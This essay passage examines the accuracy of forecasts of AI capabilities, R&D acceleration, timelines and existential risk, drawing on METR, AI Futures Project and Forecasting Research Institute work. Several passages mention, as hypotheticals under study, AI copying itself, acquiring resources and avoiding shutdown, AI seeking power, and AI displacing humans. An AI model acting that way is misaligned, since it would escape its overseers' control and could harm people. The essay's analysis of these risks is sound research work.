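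The researchers' median of 2054 is also more reasonable than a 28-year error suggests. It means a 50% chance by 2054. If the chance was the same every year, that implies about a 5% chance by the end of 2026, although researchers who expected AI to keep improving would have given the early years a lower chance. In Alexander's example, forecasters in summer 2026 also gave about a 5% chance of a solution by the end of the year. Their error is clearer, because they had seen nearly all of the progress that led to the solution.

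A specialist in fluid dynamics might have done better. Both OpenAI and a rival effort by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster relied heavily on work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had used an unusual method to show that related equations could break down in this way, though one condition was still missing. Once that method existed, a century of failure on the problem was a poor guide to how close a solution was. The method was a broken leg, in Meehl's sense, that only a few people in the world could have spotted. Even they would have had to guess how good AI was about to become, and Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that AI had not fitted well into his own work until recently.

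Hassabis, who predicted a year and a half, was wrong about which company but very nearly right about the date. That counts in favor of Todd's view of company leaders, though it is also the one remark people now remember.

### Which trend line?

Assuming that the trend would continue was one of the best strategies in the 2022 tournament. Since then, it has often led forecasters to underestimate AI progress, because the trend got steeper.

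METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the 2026 version of the data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from a five-hour horizon, the older trend leads to 16 hours after one year and the newer one to 50. Each trend fits part of the record, so a forecaster again has to choose a reference class, in this case which part to extrapolate from. The post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

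Todd faced the same choice in early 2025, when it was unclear whether a recent burst of progress would last, and often chose a number halfway between the two trends. Progress then followed the faster one. Choosing the midpoint is usually sensible, although it will be wrong whichever trend continues, because the error is smaller than it would be from choosing the wrong trend.

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast AI models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, the new model Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast already looked much too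 conservative, and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

The measurement behind this revision was imprecise. METR's test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the 95% range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the bottom of the range was hardly above the previous model's score. Cotra also gave weight to other evidence, such as AI agents writing a working web browser or compiler. A trend line becomes hard to use when the test has too few tasks that are difficult enough for the newest models, which is most likely to happen during the fast progress that people want to measure.

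Statisticians can test for a change of slope after it has happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such tests help forecasters choose which trend line to extend today, but they don't predict the next change.

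### Twice as fast

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

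METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combines a measured index with expert judgment. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The specialists who made this estimate had read a lot of confidential material. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

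Few forecasters had expected a speed-up this large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Six weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one of its models.

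The most detailed public forecasts came from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group builds mathematical models of how AI could speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which is roughly 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model, which used settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo.

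The group then changed its forecasts sharply. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By November 10, every member who made a forecast thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

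It was the latest of several changes of direction:

| Date | The group's view |
|---|---|
| 2025 | *AI 2027* puts the takeover of AI research in 2027 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one |
| February 2026 | Measured progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
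| August 2026 | Forecasts get slightly shorter |
| November 2026 | AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario |

The rows don't all concern the same milestone, and the November figure covers only how much AI is speeding up research. Overall, though, the group forecast 2027, moved away from it and came back within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared a range of measures with the scenario, and they later raised the 65% figure to about 75% as more data came in.

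The group deserves credit for publishing every change to its forecasts and grading its own predictions. Frequent updating was a mark of good forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, but if new evidence keeps causing large reversals in a forecast, either the evidence is very noisy or the forecaster is giving each new piece too much weight.

### What went wrong in the model

Lifland and colleagues examined whether the model had bad settings or a bad structure. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns the stage when AI has almost automated coding but companies still want human engineers.

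That would make sense given how the model developed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the December 2025 version had later dates largely because the group had come to expect less of a speed-up before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate, if it is right, is evidence of such a speed-up. The correction looked prudent in December, after a year of slower progress than the scenario had predicted, but it is the likely source of the miss.

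The group already distrusted time horizon, one of the model's main inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group had also begun to use revenue and programmers' reported productivity, but these changes moved the forecasts only slightly.

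The new forecasts come partly from simple trend lines. Extending the recent rate of progress gives a superhuman AI researcher between July and the end of 2027, depending on the details, and extending programmers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group also used its old model but kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which have a median of February 2027. The median moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

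Throwing away the mismatches treats METR's figure as if it were known, which is generous to an estimate that could easily be 1.3. Suppose a speed-up of 1.7 really had a 4% chance beforehand, and that METR would report one 90% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After the report, the chance that it is real is

(0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 27%

The 90% and 10% are invented, and the 4%, like the collider physicists' 10^−40, depends on the model being sound. If there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such a speed-up in that case, the starting probability rises from 4% to about 9%, and the probability after METR's report rises to 48%. The report should therefore have made a believer in the old model doubt it, but not convinced them that the speed-up had happened.

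### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR found a smaller acceleration, of 1.4 times, when it included models from every developer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of running comments, attributes the gap to companies speeding up at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may therefore just be benefiting from reasoning models later than OpenAI did, with AI's help in research playing a smaller part than METR thinks.

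In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that computing power for experiments is a likely driver. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later thought people were updating too quickly. Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research isn't evidence that AI will soon match experts in every other field, where data may be much harder to collect.

The past year's scores look much the same under either explanation, but the explanations imply different future trends. If AI is doing most of the work of improving AI, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and a straight-line forecast will again be too slow. If the cause is a new training method that arrived late, the pace should settle at its new level or fall back.

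The trend lines also may not reflect how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own research. Extending the time-horizon trend to September 2026 gives tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% success, whereas OpenAI's central estimate for its real work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about nine. Benchmarks favor tasks that are tidier than real work and that a computer can grade.

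Critics replied that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be well ahead of both companies. The 26.7-hour figure is also Naam's conversion from another index, not a METR measurement. But even if the true gap is a tenth of this estimate, a forecaster who correctly predicted every benchmark would still have badly misjudged the length of job an AI could be trusted to finish.

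## Does any advantage carry over to transformative AI?

The 2022 tournament that asked for forecasts of AI test scores also asked how likely AI was to kill a large part of humanity. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median answers:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
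|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups' estimates differed by a factor of 8 for extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. The experts also disagreed with one another. The middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

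Despite these differences, both groups wanted more work on AI risk. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both gave AI the largest share.

### Four months of paid argument

Participants debated their forecasts in teams and could earn money by persuading others. Few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

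Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the outcome is too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But that pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities. Someone who believes this should expect the next few years to look fairly ordinary.

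The format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled long text threads, teams of mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts weren't a random sample of specialists either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Studying AI may have made them worried, but they may also have chosen to study it because they already were. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned, which could also be explained either way.

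### Why short-run accuracy doesn't settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate short-run forecasters had agreed about long-run risk, that would have been a reason to trust their estimates.

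This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and low estimates of AI risk is 0.3, but luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in measured accuracy. The observed correlation would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people.

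Even a perfect measure of forecasting accuracy might not help, since the questions covered subjects such as the price of hydrogen. Someone who forecasts those well may have no special insight into whether an advanced AI would be controllable. The missing correlation removes one possible reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it doesn't make the experts' 3% more credible. The experts' better forecasts of AI test scores don't make it more credible either, because those scores are weak evidence of whether AI would kill anyone.

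Good forecasters don't all give low estimates of the risk from AI, either. A reader of the announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gives a higher estimate than the average superforecaster.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views for eight weeks. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

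The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Argument doesn't fully explain even this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public beginning to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

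Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups' other forecasts suggest where they part ways:

| Forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
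| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups agree about what AI will be able to do by 2100, but their estimates of when it will take over from humans differ by four centuries. Even the skeptics see a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years. "Severe harm" is much broader than existential catastrophe and includes the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

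### Turning a distant dispute into nearer tests

Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so the project looked for events by 2030 that would change people's minds. It used conditional forecasts, which are probabilities stated on the assumption that some other event happens first. A person's forecasts should satisfy

risk now = (chance of event × risk if it happens) + (chance of no event × risk if it doesn't)

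One of the best test questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned person's numbers in this table are invented, assuming a 40% chance of the finding:

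| | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| Risk if METR finds it | 35% | 1% | 34 points |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 points |

In this example, the finding would alarm both people but widen their disagreement. In the actual project, the participants' answers implied that resolving this question would, on average, narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

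The test could be much more informative for an onlooker who trusts the two people equally and so puts the risk at about 10%. The concerned person thought the finding 40 times as likely as the other person did, so it should raise the onlooker's trust in the concerned person to 98% and the estimated risk to 34%. If METR doesn't find the ability, the onlooker's estimate should fall to about 4%. But this assumes that whoever is right about the ability is also right about the danger it poses, which is what the two sides dispute.

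METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When the study asked them to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were nearly the same, at 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

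The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. They still disagreed when asked to assume that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events, while experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could match humans at most work. The exact medians are not very informative, because there were only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is relevant only to the dispute about the speed of progress, where the groups were already close.

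### When the condition comes true

Conditional forecasts are useful only if people act on them when the condition is met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

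Most participants expected AI to do this only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, so the experts' own answers implied that the risk was now five times their baseline.

The increase didn't appear in a later survey of 77 superforecasters and specialists, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different samples, so this doesn't show that anyone abandoned a forecast. It may also be reasonable to worry less about AI passing a test once it has done so and no epidemic has followed. If so, the original 1.5% was too high.

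The later survey also asked people to predict the result of a real experiment. A nonprofit, Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks, and randomly chose about half of them to have help from AI. These are the shares that completed all three:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
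| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were much closer to the result than the virologists'. This is the best evidence that their advantage might extend to questions about AI risk, but it comes from a single experiment, and the differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant. There were about five successes without AI and four with it. These results rule out anything near the virologists' forecast of 40%, but AI could still have doubled a novice's small chance of success.

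After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. The 2022 debate had produced no such convergence. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, which alone could have caused the convergence.

### Which past cases fit?

The skeptics in the 2023 project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They saw AI as another technology, like electricity, and no technology has yet caused human extinction. The concerned group started from the effects of a more intelligent species arriving, such as when humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents.

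Suppose the comparison with species implies a 50% chance of existential catastrophe and the comparison with technologies implies none. Giving the species comparison a weight of 40% produces the concerned group's estimate of 20%, while a weight of 0.24% produces the skeptics' 0.12%. Counting more extinct mammals or more harmless inventions won't show which weight is right. AI differs from both sets of cases, since the extinct mammals didn't design humans and the earlier inventions can't make plans.

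Another possible reference class is predictions of the end of the world. All of them have failed, but no one would be left to record a correct one. A record of deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that such a record would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from current AI, which isn't what people are worried about.

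Some forecasters avoid choosing a class by breaking the risk into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that AI able to plan and act strategically would be feasible by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build it, a 40% chance that making it safe would be much harder than making it merely attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in very damaging ways. Each step assumes the ones before it:

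0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135

or about 14%. Halving every number would reduce the result sixteenfold, to 0.8%. The steps show where two people disagree, but each number is still a judgment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) even works in the opposite direction, choosing probabilities for the steps that reproduce well-known people's overall guesses.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

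The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or with a reliable theory. Asteroid forecasts have both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics links an asteroid's size to the damage. Forecasts of extinction from AI have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

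A good track record could be a third justification, but they argue that nobody can have one for such rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know every event's true probability, except that one never goes below 1%. By their estimate, telling the two apart by Brier score would take about a trillion questions. That estimate is too high because it is based on the two answering different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Their conclusion still holds, because nobody can put together even 1,000 questions that resemble human extinction from AI.

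Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but don't discuss them. They think a government that wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the risk estimate behind the restriction, while its critics don't have to justify their own estimates.

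Molly Hickman, who worked on forecasting at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that everyone in this debate relies on forecasts, including Narayanan and Kapoor. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is itself a forecast, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be. Karger similarly argues that people in policy debates generally assume a risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large it is.

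Hickman's own example shows one benefit of writing the numbers down. In it, a person puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which the person considers 1% likely. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the person's starting figure. Nobody could have caught the contradiction if the person had only called the risk "very unlikely".

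Consistent numbers can still be wrong, though. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that long-term forecasts shouldn't guide policy until there is conclusive evidence of their accuracy. We can never get that evidence for extinction forecasts, so this rule would mean ignoring them permanently, and governments would still have to decide what to do about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor better address this problem by proposing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, but someone still has to decide how wide the range should be.

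### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

The tournament couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and they scored better the closer these predictions were. The hope is that careful people converge on the truth, so the best way to predict a careful group's forecasts is to work out the right answer. In tests on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

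Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, compared with 3% among all experts, but that top fifth included only five people.

These results are weak evidence that the risk is low. People tend to assume that others think as they do. If most of the group gives low estimates, someone who also gives a low estimate will predict the group's forecasts well without any special insight, and someone who is worried will guess too high. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate other people's forecasts. In a group where most people were worried, the same tendency would make the worried participants more accurate at predicting the group.

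The superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting what other superforecasters would say. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

Reciprocal scoring gives people little reason to report private knowledge. An engineer might find a dangerous fault in a system that the rest of the panel considers safe. If the others can't see the evidence, the engineer's best prediction of their forecasts is still a low risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians published in 2022 are now an obvious guide to what others will forecast next time. Future estimates might therefore agree more closely even if nobody has learned anything.

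AI forecasters could have the same problem, since they may also have read those medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks, which the institute launched in September 2026. Alexander considers it an open question how well such systems' accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to less traditional ones, including conditional forecasts.

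### What the 2026 panel expects

LEAP, the expert panel that underestimated AI's test scores, has also forecast AI's overall effect. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had panelists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Their average probabilities for the top three levels were:

| Level of impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
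| 8: technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Superforecasters and experts both gave roughly a one-in-three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture within 14 years. In nine months, the average level that superforecasters expected had risen from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The two groups had disagreed widely about extinction in 2022, but they now almost agreed about AI's importance.

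The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much as a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Since the forecasters left a 20% chance that it won't happen this century, the overall chance by those dates is about 40%.

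Critics have objected to the wording of another LEAP question, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually say that each description fit best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% chance. But a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report after the criticism, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

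Another complaint was that even the slow scenario had AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, with no option for less progress. A co-author of the report replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is reasonable, but extreme options can still influence what people consider normal. The questions about impact and AGI dates asked for probabilities, so the first objection doesn't apply to them.

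### Capability, transformation and catastrophe

"Transformative AI" combines claims that need different evidence. One is that AI will become able to do most human work. Researchers can measure AI's abilities and score forecasts of them within months, so data and track records should help most here, despite forecasters' large recent errors. But the definition matters a great deal. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy.

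Whether AI will transform society depends on how widely people use it, how fast factories and power plants can expand, and what governments allow, so past technologies are relevant evidence. Several of the 2022 tournament's questions about the wider economy will resolve in 2030, including those on the share of people in the labor force and software's share of the American economy. A large transformation could be good. In LEAP's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

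Forecasting an AI catastrophe requires further assumptions, such as that AI systems will develop dangerous goals and that people will fail to stop them. Laboratory tests can provide evidence about some of these, but no one has a scored record of forecasting the catastrophe itself. The institute reports that LEAP's experts more recently put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, somewhat lower than the 0.35% and 5% given by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. The two panels had different members, so the lower estimates may not mean that experts changed their minds.

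A survey after the 2022 tournament suggests that better forecasts of AI's abilities could settle only part of the dispute. The superforecasters who answered had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. They put the extinction risk at 1% if AGI arrived by then, which implies a risk of about 0.11% if it did not. Raising the chance of AGI to 40%, about what LEAP's superforecasters now give for 2047, would roughly double the overall risk to 0.47%. If AGI by 2070 were certain, the superforecasters' estimate would be 1% and the experts' 6%.
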